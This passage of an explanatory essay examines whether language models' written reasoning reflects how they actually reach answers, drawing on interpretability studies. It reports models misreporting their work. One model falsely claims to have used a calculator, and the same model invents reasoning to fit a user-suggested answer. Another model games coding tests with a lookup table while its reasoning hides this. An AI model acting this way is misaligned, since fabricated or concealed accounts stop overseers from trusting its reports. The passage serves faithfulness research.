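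Cahlik and colleagues then had the models write a short list of intermediate results first and produce both the answer and the explanation from that list. Agreement between the answer and the explanation rose from 63% to 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 47% to 99.5% for Phi-4. Llama's answers were right only 89% of the time, so when its list was wrong, the answer and the explanation usually went wrong together, as they should if the explanation is faithful. But the researchers trained the models to work from the list, so the result shows that written reasoning can be faithful, not that it usually is.

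In the study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal computation and sometimes didn't. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity showed it working out the root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, it couldn't do the calculation. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, the cosine had to be multiplied by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit.

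A model may also choose its answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the reasoning began. Pushing that activity in a direction associated with another answer shifted the final answer far more than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. On such questions, the written reasoning may be correct but have little to do with how the model chose its answer.

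In coding tasks, comparing a model's written reasoning with its program can show what the reasoning leaves out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on programming tasks where it could see some of the tests. The model learned to write programs that look up the expected outputs of those tests in a table, and many of these programs failed the hidden tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning often contained only general remarks about debugging, with no mention of the table. With three modified training methods, the model mentioned the table more often, but it didn't necessarily stop using it.

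Reasoning written before an answer is not reliably more faithful than a justification written afterward. In Hong and Roth's experiments, it was no better for predicting the models' answers, and Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion from reasoning traces as from explanations written for the user. Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model needs it to get the answer. Cahlik's models couldn't classify the numbers without writing out the steps, whereas Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything. An examiner can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning about an algorithm by changing an intermediate result in it. If the final answer doesn't change accordingly, the model probably got it some other way.

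### Describing one method and using another

Some writers argue that an unfaithful account shows that the model has learned to recite the textbook method without using it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models use one set of memorized patterns to explain arithmetic and another to do it. If so, a perfect explanation of multiplication is no evidence that the model multiplies that way, or that it can multiply at all.

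The paper also wrongly argues that multiplication is beyond TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits that limits what a model can compute in a single pass. Circuits in this class can multiply whole numbers. "Memorized patterns" is a poor description of Claude's addition, because although the model had memorized the single-digit sums, it used the same features in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. Beckmann and Queloz treat circuits like the one for addition as evidence that models can implement general, reusable algorithms. By that standard, Claude may have understood addition while misreporting which algorithm it used.

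The opposing position is that people can't report how they add either. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes a classic study in which first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as they would if they were counting up. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting, so the researchers proposed that adults remember the answers. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the rival theory that adults still count, but quickly and automatically. According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, most children over ten report that they remember the answer. If the counting is automatic, though, they might not notice it. Nobody concludes from this dispute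 that adults don't understand addition. People also recognize faces and familiar types of problem without being able to say how.

The two positions concern different senses of understanding. If understanding is the internal state that produces the answer, an unfaithful account is a serious problem, because it describes a state that did not produce the answer. If understanding an algorithm means being able to explain, trace, adapt and justify it, a model can understand the method it described even if it computed 36 + 59 another way, as long as it can also use the method it described.

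People who can describe carrying can usually do it on paper, so the comparison with people supports the case that the model understands carrying only if the model can do it too. An examiner could ask it to add 36 and 57 in base 8, which uses the digits 0 to 7. The ones add up to thirteen, which is one eight and 5, so the model should write 5 and carry 1. The next column adds up to nine, which is one eight and 1, so the answer is 115. The digit sums that Claude had memorized for base 10 would give a last digit of 3. If a model gets such sums right and can explain why each carried 1 is worth eight in the column it came from, it understands carrying in the sense that teachers usually test, even if it adds in base 10 by another method and misreports that method.
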